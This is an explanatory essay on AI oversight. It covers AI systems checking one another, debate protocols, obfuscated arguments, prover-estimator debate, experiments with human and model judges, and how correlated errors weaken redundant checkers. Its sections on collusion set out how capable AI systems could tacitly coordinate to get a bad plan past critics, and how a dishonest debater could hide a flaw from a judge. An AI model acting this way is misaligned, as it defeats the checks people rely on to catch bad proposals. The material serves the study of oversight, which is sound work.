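The research group AI Impacts held an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy that year, with $25,000 in prizes. The entrants disagreed even about the goal. Gabriel Recchia asked whether people should simply build more datasets, while Oscar Delaney argued tentatively against making AI systems "wise". The competition collected arguments and did not test what AI could do. Its judges had to rely on their own sense of good philosophy, as anyone judging an AI's philosophy would.

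People can recognise good philosophy that they didn't produce, which gives some reason for hope. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two examples of people who have a justified true belief but don't seem to have knowledge. The examples convinced most philosophers that knowledge requires more than justified true belief. An AI could look for counterexamples like these, or for contradictions in a government's stated values, and people could judge each one by reading it.

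A sceptic can answer that Gettier only refuted a theory. Philosophers still don't agree on what should replace it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, roughly a third of respondents favoured each of the three main families of ethical theory. An AI trained to win philosophers' approval might learn to please one school, or to write arguments that are hard to answer. The sceptic has the stronger case when an AI recommends which values a plan should serve, because people have no agreed way to check the recommendation. People can more safely ask an AI to find mistakes in the moral arguments they already rely on.

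## AI systems that check one another's proposals

People who can't find the flaws in an AI's proposal can ask other AI systems to look for them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that this could work even if all the systems were superintelligent and people trusted none of them. Several systems would propose answers, others with different training and jobs would criticise those answers, and people would choose among them. Drexler wanted to use such a group on AI safety and on military stability between states, with some systems planning attacks and others planning defences.

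Drexler applied the idea to large plans in a 2025 essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. In his proposal, AI models compete to write plans and to criticise them. People choose a plan, with advice from other AI systems that compete to point out problems. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps while further systems report on progress, so people can revise the plan as it proceeds. This avoids a weakness in Bostrom's idea of comparing the answers of several oracles, because a critic can find faults in a plan without having come up with the same plan itself.

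The obvious danger is that the proposers and critics collude to get a bad plan accepted. Drexler lists conditions that make this hard:

- Many systems take part, so a plot needs many members.
- The plot fails if a single member exposes it.
- The systems differ in their training and aims, and some of them have the job of finding fault with the others.
- Information can pass between them only through a few restricted channels.
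- Each system answers once, with no memory of earlier rounds and little sight of what the others do, so it can't build up trust or punish a traitor.
- The systems don't share knowledge of their situation, such as who else is taking part.

He points out that engineers would want most of these conditions anyway, since varied proposers and critics also give better answers.

Suppose each critic has an independent 10% chance of exposing a bad plan. One critic will usually miss it, but 20 critics have an 88% chance of exposing it and 50 have a 99.5% chance. But 50 copies of one model might do no better than one, and Drexler says that for some purposes people should count copies as a single source. More critics also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 1% of good plans, 50 independent critics will raise at least one false objection to 39% of them, so someone still has to decide which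 objections are right.

### Whether the systems would collude

Yudkowsky thinks Drexler's arrangement would fail against systems much smarter than people. If twenty such systems could all do better by cooperating than betraying one another, he expects them to find a way to cooperate, perhaps one that no human had considered. They might not even need to exchange messages, because each could predict how the others would reason. People couldn't join the agreement, because they can't predict the systems well enough.

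The systems could collude without wanting the same thing. Suppose two of them want control of the world's computers for different purposes. If one exposes the other, people shut both down and neither gets anything. If both keep quiet, each has a 50% chance of getting everything, so both do better by keeping quiet. The argument fails if their aims are exactly opposed, because then whatever one gains the other loses. Yudkowsky doubts that developers could produce such a pair with current training methods, which give them little control over a system's aims.

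Drexler replies that this objection depends on every capable system being a mind with lasting aims of its own, but a system can be superhuman at a task without having any. He also claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so his opponents would have to show that every arrangement fails. Systems clever enough to infer that others like them exist could also infer that some of the others are unlike them and have the job of catching them, which would make collusion look risky.

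Drexler's logic is sound, but people who rely on a group of AI critics need to know that their own arrangement works. Some of his conditions are hard to meet with today's language models, which learn from much the same text and often run on the open internet. Yudkowsky accepts that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would betray one another, but asks whether developers could find it in time.

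His second objection is that systems watching one another for deception have to become good at thinking about deception and other minds, which he would rather they never learned to do. He thinks it would be safer, though still probably fatal, to build one AI that works on a single engineering problem, with an alarm that sounds if it starts to think about minds at all.

Yudkowsky also accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asks what they could do to stop a stronger AI from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answers that the weaker systems could design and test defences, which people could build before the stronger AI existed. Yudkowsky and Christiano have the same disagreement over whether many modest contributions would be enough.

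On a middle view, a large, varied and carefully designed group of AI systems could make collusion very unlikely, but two unrestricted debaters would become more likely to collude as they became more capable. This matters because the method that researchers have studied most uses two debaters.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game with these rules:

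1. Two AI systems receive a question and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them said the most useful true things.
4. The winner's gain is the loser's loss.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy is to be honest, and a judge could get reliable answers from systems much more capable than the judge.

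Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming. An AI submits a large change to a program and claims that it works. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the calculation step by step to show that the value is right. The second disputes only one step, which uses a library (a package of ready-made code), and claims that the library behaves differently. The first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company's computers run a different version from the one in the documentation. The judge can settle the dispute by checking which version the computers run, without understanding the rest of the program.

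One disputed step can decide a debate because each debater has a reason to raise its strongest objection. If the second AI had known of a worse fault, it would have raised that instead. When its strongest objection fails, the judge has some reason to think that its others would fail too.

Finding the disputed step can also be quick. Suppose an AI claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, because it has wrongly counted 91. Its opponent asks how many there are in each half of the range. The AI answers 15 and 11, the opponent challenges the 11, and they keep halving the range until the AI has to defend the claim that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7 and gets 13. Finding one number takes at most seven halvings in a range of 100 and 20 in a range of a million.

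Irving and colleagues make the point precisely with complexity theory. Suppose *H* is a judge with limited computing power and *q* is the question. A judge who only checks an answer can settle problems in NP, which have the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) is true". If an opponent can reply once, the form becomes

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

which means that there is an argument *x* that the judge still accepts after hearing any possible reply *y*. With enough rounds and perfect players, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and also covers perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real systems don't play perfectly and people aren't algorithms.

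"AI Safety via Debate" describes a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture, while the judge, a neural network, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. One debater named the true digit and the other had to commit to a false one. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. Debate raised this to 88.9%, counting a digit as a failure if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. The figure fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a particular digit, so much of the benefit came from making each side state its claim in advance.

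Two of Irving and colleagues' worries about debate apply directly to plans for preventing catastrophe. Judges may refuse to give up a false belief they already hold. A debate also follows one line of argument, whereas judging a plan, like assessing safety, often means weighing many pieces of evidence together.

Debate also violates several of Drexler's conditions. To keep the two sides equally strong, Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both, and even letting each read the other's internal activity. The debaters would then be nearly identical and in constant contact, so only their opposed rewards would discourage collusion. Yudkowsky doubts whether training on opposed rewards produces systems with opposed aims. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has an independent test of honesty, so the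 two could agree on a consistent lie.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

An honest debater can refute a lie only by finding what is wrong with it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with people in all the roles. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument that both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error, which they call an obfuscated argument.

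The dishonest debater builds an obfuscated argument from relevant, natural-sounding claims that would each help the false answer and have about a 50% chance of being true. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 1 in 1,024, so at least one is almost certainly false. But the dishonest debater doesn't know which one, and so may be unable to reveal it even by accident. The honest debater can only say that each claim might be wrong.

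For example, a quick test can show that a number with several hundred digits isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can split the smaller numbers above 1 into ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but the opponent would have to find a factor to show which, and that is impractical if the number is large enough.

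Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could learn to reject this trick. In the physics debates, they found no reliable way to tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one. Some honest arguments are also long, and a single error would ruin them too. In both kinds of argument, nearly every step the judge examines is correct.

How much this matters depends on how many false steps an argument can contain before its conclusion fails. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one false step ruins it. Checking 20 steps at random gives a 2% chance of finding the false one. If it takes at least 200 false steps to ruin the conclusion, the same check has about a 99% chance of finding one when the conclusion fails. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't rest on arguments short enough or robust enough to check this way. An expert may be justified in being 90% sure of something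 without being able to write out every step for a layperson.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover must then choose one of the smaller claims and show that its probability is too high or too low. The two AIs repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

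Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of them is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true, and also says that they are almost certainly not all true. If the prover picks a claim at random and bets that the estimator's figure is too low, its average gain is

0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.

The prover can't profit from a flaw that it can't locate. The estimator can therefore reject the overall claim without pointing to the mistake.

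This protection has a drawback, because an estimator can also cast doubt on a true argument by doubting each part a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. If each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. For a chain of ten claims that must all hold, ρ is 10, so a 5% doubt about each claim could mean a 50% doubt about the conclusion. In their example of a stable argument, two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. Here ρ is 4, so a 5% doubt about each study leaves at most a 20% doubt about the conclusion.

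The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which is the safer mistake. It would therefore favour a plan with several separate safeguards, any few of which could fail without disaster, over a treaty that works only if ten governments all keep their word. The argument for the treaty depends on a chain of ten claims, so it is harder to make stable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average without much more computing power. The proof assumes that the estimator can draw on the same abilities as the prover, so it doesn't cover a weak AI checking a much stronger one. Its upper bound on the estimator's computation also grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim considered at once, which for ten claims is a factor of more than a billion. An earlier version of the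 main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, an error that three of the researchers found and corrected.

### What happened when people and models judged debates

In the 2024 paper *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for language models. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also from 2024. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge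 lacked, and results on other tasks were mixed.

Those judges lacked information that the debaters could quote. People judging a superhuman plan might have all the documents and still not understand them, so the mixed results are more relevant.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested Irving's worry about judges who already hold a view. People with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while hearing from a single AI reduced it by 1.3%. With debate, language models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

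*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also recorded what judges believed beforehand, since a judge who already knows the answer reveals little about debate. Its results for language models, with those of Khan and colleagues, are:

| Judges | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, 2024 reading test | 60% | 88% |
| Language models, 2024 reading test | 48% | 76% |
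| GPT-5.2, 2026 study | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 2026 study | 85% | 79% |

Chance could explain the fall for Claude Sonnet 4. In the 2026 study, debate made people more accurate, while accuracy in the comparison group, which heard only one AI, didn't improve (51% to 49%).

These results support having officials hear a second AI argue against a proposal. People who heard only one AI became no more accurate, but adding an opposing AI helped in both recent studies with human judges.

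In all these experiments, the researchers could score the judges because they knew the right answers. The COVID-19 claims come closest to a strategic proposal, since people disagreed about them and had strong prior beliefs, but they were factual claims for which evidence already existed. No judge had to choose between plans whose results were decades away, so a government can't use the accuracy figures to estimate how often it would choose well between such plans.

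### Critics and collaborators

A full debate may be unnecessary. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested one AI that proposed an answer and another that criticised it, on programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could check. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

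The critique helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Debate had no effect in two pairings of models. In those pairings, the critics were about as good as the judges, and the judges took the critics' objections on trust and did much less checking of their own.

The second condition is easier to meet for a program than for a policy. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can check by running the program on that input. The judge has no similar test for a claim that a treaty will push a government into secret research, and may have to either take the critic's word or ignore the claim. Critics could still help with the parts of a plan that people can check, such as its arithmetic, its sources and whether its clauses contradict one another.

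Some judges do better when the two AI systems cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step until they reached a shared answer, which the judge then assessed. With one pair, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, this beat debate by an average of 6.3% for the weakest judges but did worse by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger levels of judge. The paper suggests that weak judges find it easier to follow an agreed solution than to decide between two sophisticated arguments.

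People would be weak judges of a superhuman AI, which seems to favour having AI systems cooperate rather than debate. But cooperation removes the opposed rewards that debate relies on to prevent collusion. Cooperation is therefore reasonable if the main danger is honest error, but a poor method if both systems might try to get the same bad plan accepted.

### When the judge falls further behind

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how well weaker systems can supervise stronger ones as the gap between them grows. It measures ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player 400 points behind an opponent should score about 9%. It models a series of steps in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones, much like the plan for each generation of AI to help align the next. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success depends heavily on the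 task:

| Task | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles and lying | 13.5% |
| Finding a back door in computer code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances of successful oversight fall further as the stronger system becomes more capable. Oversight works best by far in debate, but even there it would fail almost half the time, which is far too often for an irreversible decision. The wargames are probably the closest to strategic planning, and they have the lowest success rate. These estimates come from models playing particular games, so they are better evidence that a growing capability gap is dangerous than of how often a government's critics would fail.

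It would help to keep the gap in ability between the proposer and its critics small, most directly by choosing critics about as capable as the proposer. But the systems closest to it in ability may well be copies of it or closely related models, with the same training and blind spots, and Drexler's argument that collusion can be avoided depends on the critics being different.

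## How independent separate checkers are

A second checker is useful only if it catches bad proposals that the first one missed. Two checkers' errors are independent if knowing that a proposal fooled one doesn't change the odds that it fooled the other. Errors are often not independent, even without collusion, because different checkers can find the same things difficult. Software engineers measured this effect in the 1980s.

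### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers protect machines by adding spare parts. Physical parts wear out more or less independently, so the spare usually works when the original breaks. A spare copy of a program has all the faults of the original, so engineers proposed that separate teams write different versions from one specification. A computer would run all the versions and use the majority output. As *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains, this works only to the extent that design faults cause independent failures.

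Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption:

1. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another.
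2. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, so that the screening wouldn't remove faults that several programs shared.
3. The researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If version *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two versions fail on the same test is

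1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ) − Σ *p*ᵢ ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − *p*ⱼ),

which is one minus the chance of no failures and the chance of exactly one. For these programs, the formula predicts about 127 joint failures in a million tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). There were 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than independence allows. On two of the tests, eight versions failed together.

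In one pair of programs, version 3 from Virginia failed 2,297 times and version 20 from Irvine failed 936 times. They failed together on 325 tests, compared with about two expected if their failures had been independent.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Neither mistake came from the specification. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

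Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also suggest that testing may remove careless slips more easily than shared misunderstandings. If so, when people check each version more thoroughly, other versions will share a larger proportion of its remaining faults.

### The dispute over the result

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of writing several versions of a program, and his former students. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) quotes their objections. The critics blamed the experiment's results on casual programming methods, a small problem and too little testing. In their own experiment, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

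Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail independently. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test for it, using 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected independence. This account comes from one side of the dispute, but the NASA result is hard to dismiss.

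The critics were also attacking a stronger claim than the one Knight and Leveson had made. The experiment showed that voting was well worth using. The average version failed about 700 times in a million tests, while the average majority vote of three versions failed about 40 times. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed about once, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated its failure rate about fortyfold.

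Testing can't always show how large the overestimate is. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems that must be extremely reliable. For example, if two safeguards each fail once in 100,000 uses, independence predicts a joint failure once in 10 billion. Distinguishing that rate from once in a billion would take billions of tests.

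### The experiment repeated with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 screening tests. On a million new inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

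The most common mistake was again geometric. The program had to find the smallest circle around three points, but many versions drew the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages. In 81 of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

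Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents, because a majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173, and the improvement from voting would have been much smaller. Voting corrected the bad program's failures when the other two programs were right, but it couldn't correct the circle mistake when two of the three had made it.

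A broader study by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, reached a similar result. It collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models. On average, a single program solved a problem completely 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five did so 91% of the time. This gain was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Programs were also more likely to fail together on unusual inputs, such as the largest values the problem allowed, where a second check is most needed.

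### Committees and teams of people

Human reviewers often disagree. In 2014, the organisers of the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same 166 papers without telling them which papers were being reviewed twice. The committees disagreed about 43 of them (26%). Both accepted 22, about twice as many as if they had chosen at random, but each committee rejected roughly half of what the other accepted. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed about 23%.

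Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, looked at the papers' citations seven years later. The reviewers' scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but for proposals about existential risk, this weakness is less serious than the reverse would be, because catching bad proposals matters more than identifying good ones.

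Researchers can disagree even when they have the same data. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant effect. Estimates ranged from darker-skinned players having slightly lower odds of a red card than lighter-skinned players to having almost three times the odds. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their earlier beliefs explained much of the difference.

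Breznau and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams to use the same surveys to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams reached conflicting conclusions. Breznau and colleagues recorded every analytical decision they could identify, but these decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the teams' numerical results.

When two checkers disagree on a question that has a right answer, at least one of them must be wrong. If two committees disagree on 26% of papers, their error rates must therefore add up to at least 26%, so their average error rate is at least 13%. Calculating this minimum doesn't require knowing any of the right answers.

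Two checkers who agree may both be wrong. Even if all 29 teams had found the same effect, they would still have relied on the same data, which counted red cards but didn't describe the fouls. Their agreement couldn't have shown whether the players had committed different kinds of foul. Similarly, ten safety papers can agree and all be wrong because they share a false assumption.

### How often language models make the same mistake

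AI checkers are cheap enough to use in large numbers, so it matters how much their errors overlap. Counting how often two models agree exaggerates the overlap, since two accurate models agree whenever both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures agreement only on questions that both models got wrong. Among 71 models answering questions with four options, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models, mostly answering questions with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

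Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same underlying design or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, a model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller company, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

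Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would fool independent thinkers too. Some of the official answers are also wrong. Both sets of questions came from the MMLU family of tests, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 6.5% of the questions in the original test contain errors. When the official answer is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing a mistake, which may explain part of the increase among accurate models.

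Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If two such models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four possible answers, both would be right 64% of the time and they would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 75% of the questions, κ is about 0.28. Independent models score 0, and identical models that put all their probability on one answer for each question score 1. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every answer, so an answer given a probability of 51% counts differently from one given 99%.

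Among 130 models, the errors of the more capable ones were more alike by this measure. Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%. An AI may therefore judge a similar AI's plan too favourably, even if neither is trying to deceive anyone.

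Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent opinions a whole panel provides. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence related to another, for example whether it followed from it or contradicted it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time.

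When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed.

Kohli calculates that human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges on the same task. However, the right answer was the majority view of 100 people, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct and this comparison can't reveal it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat better result for a different panel of AI judges, in which ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

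### What a second checker adds

A small overlap can undo much of the benefit of a second checker. In the earlier example, an AI writes 1,000 proposals, 10 of them good, and one checker passes 90% of the good and 5% of the bad, so about 15% of what it accepts is good. Now suppose that people accept a proposal only if a second checker, with the same error rates, also passes it. If the errors are independent:

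1. The original checker passes 9 good proposals, and the new one passes 90% of those, leaving 8.1.
2. The original checker passes 49.5 of the 990 bad proposals, and the new one passes 5% of those, leaving about 2.5.
3. The good share is 8.1 / (8.1 + 2.5), or about 77%.

Suppose instead that half of the bad proposals each checker passes have a flaw that neither can detect. Both checkers pass these 24.75 proposals. Each also passes another 24.75 bad proposals because of errors specific to it, and about 0.6 of these overlap by chance. Both checkers therefore accept about 25.4 of the same bad proposals, so the share of accepted proposals that are good is 8.1 / (8.1 + 25.4), or about 24%.

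The good share falls quickly even when the shared blind spot is small:

| Share of each checker's bad passes due to a common blind spot | Bad proposals both accept | Good share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 77% |
| 10% | 7.0 | 54% |
| 25% | 13.8 | 37% |
| 50% | 25.4 | 24% |
| 100% | 49.5 | 14% |

In the last row, two checkers do slightly worse than one, because the second rejects some good proposals without catching any bad ones.

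The AI judges' measured errors suggest that the lower half of the table is realistic. If two checkers each pass a fraction *f* of bad proposals and their errors have a correlation of *r*, both pass a fraction *f*² + *rf*(1 − *f*) of them. With *f* at 5% and the nine-judge panel's correlation of 0.39, both checkers would accept about 21 bad proposals, and 28% of the proposals they both accept would be good. Nobody knows whether that correlation would hold for proposals about existential risk.

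Adding a third checker helps only if it doesn't share the others' blind spot. In the 50% case, a third checker with the same blind spot would reduce the good share from 24% to 23%, while one whose errors were independent of the others' would raise it to about 85%.

### Making checkers more independent

Checkers can work from different data, but the evidence that this helps AI checkers is indirect, because models from different companies differ in many ways besides their training data. Nogueira's team got almost twice as much of the possible gain from mixing models as from using a single model, while changing the wording of the request made hardly any difference. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in a random starting value for training, and at 0.24 on average between different models. Some combinations were much better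 than others, so people could measure how much checkers' errors overlap and choose the least similar checkers. They would have to pay for test questions with known answers, and the best combination may include a weaker model.

Agreement between different methods can be stronger evidence than agreement between similar ones. In 1913, the physicist Jean Perrin compared about a dozen ways of estimating how many molecules there are in a standard amount of a substance. They relied on phenomena as unrelated as the motion of tiny particles in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. The estimates all fell between about 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. So many unrelated errors would have been very unlikely to produce nearly the same number, so the agreement helped to convince scientists that atoms exist.

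Changing the method doesn't always remove a shared error. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made several programs fail together. They suggest that the people who design tests overlook the same cases as the programmers. Using several methods also takes more kinds of expertise, and some methods, such as trials, can't be used for every proposal.

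Checkers also need a reason to report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment there in which some factories instead received a randomly chosen auditor, paid from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and auditors later earned more for accuracy. These changes made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. It also relied on repeat measurements, which are expensive and have no equivalent for a plan whose results are decades away. People could still stop a plan's author from choosing or paying its checkers.

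Hiding checkers' verdicts from one another also helps. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, an FBI examiner matched a fingerprint from the case to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two other FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed, but the print belonged to someone else. A US Justice Department inquiry found that Mayfield's print was unusually similar to the one from the case, and that the examiner who verified the match already knew the first examiner's conclusion.

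Itiel Dror and colleagues then tested how much such knowledge matters. They showed each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched years earlier, and said it was the pair from the Mayfield case. Only one examiner still called it a match. The study was tiny, but Lorenz and colleagues (2011) found a similar effect in a larger experiment. When 144 students could see other people's answers to factual questions, their own answers became more alike, but the group did not become more accurate.

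Isolation can't prevent mistakes that come from the problem itself. The students in Virginia and California worked 3,000 miles apart and still made the same errors. Isolation also stops checkers from correcting one another, which is how debate is supposed to help. People can get some of the benefits of both isolation and debate by having each checker record a verdict before any discussion. This takes more time, and each checker has to examine the whole proposal instead of starting from someone else's work.
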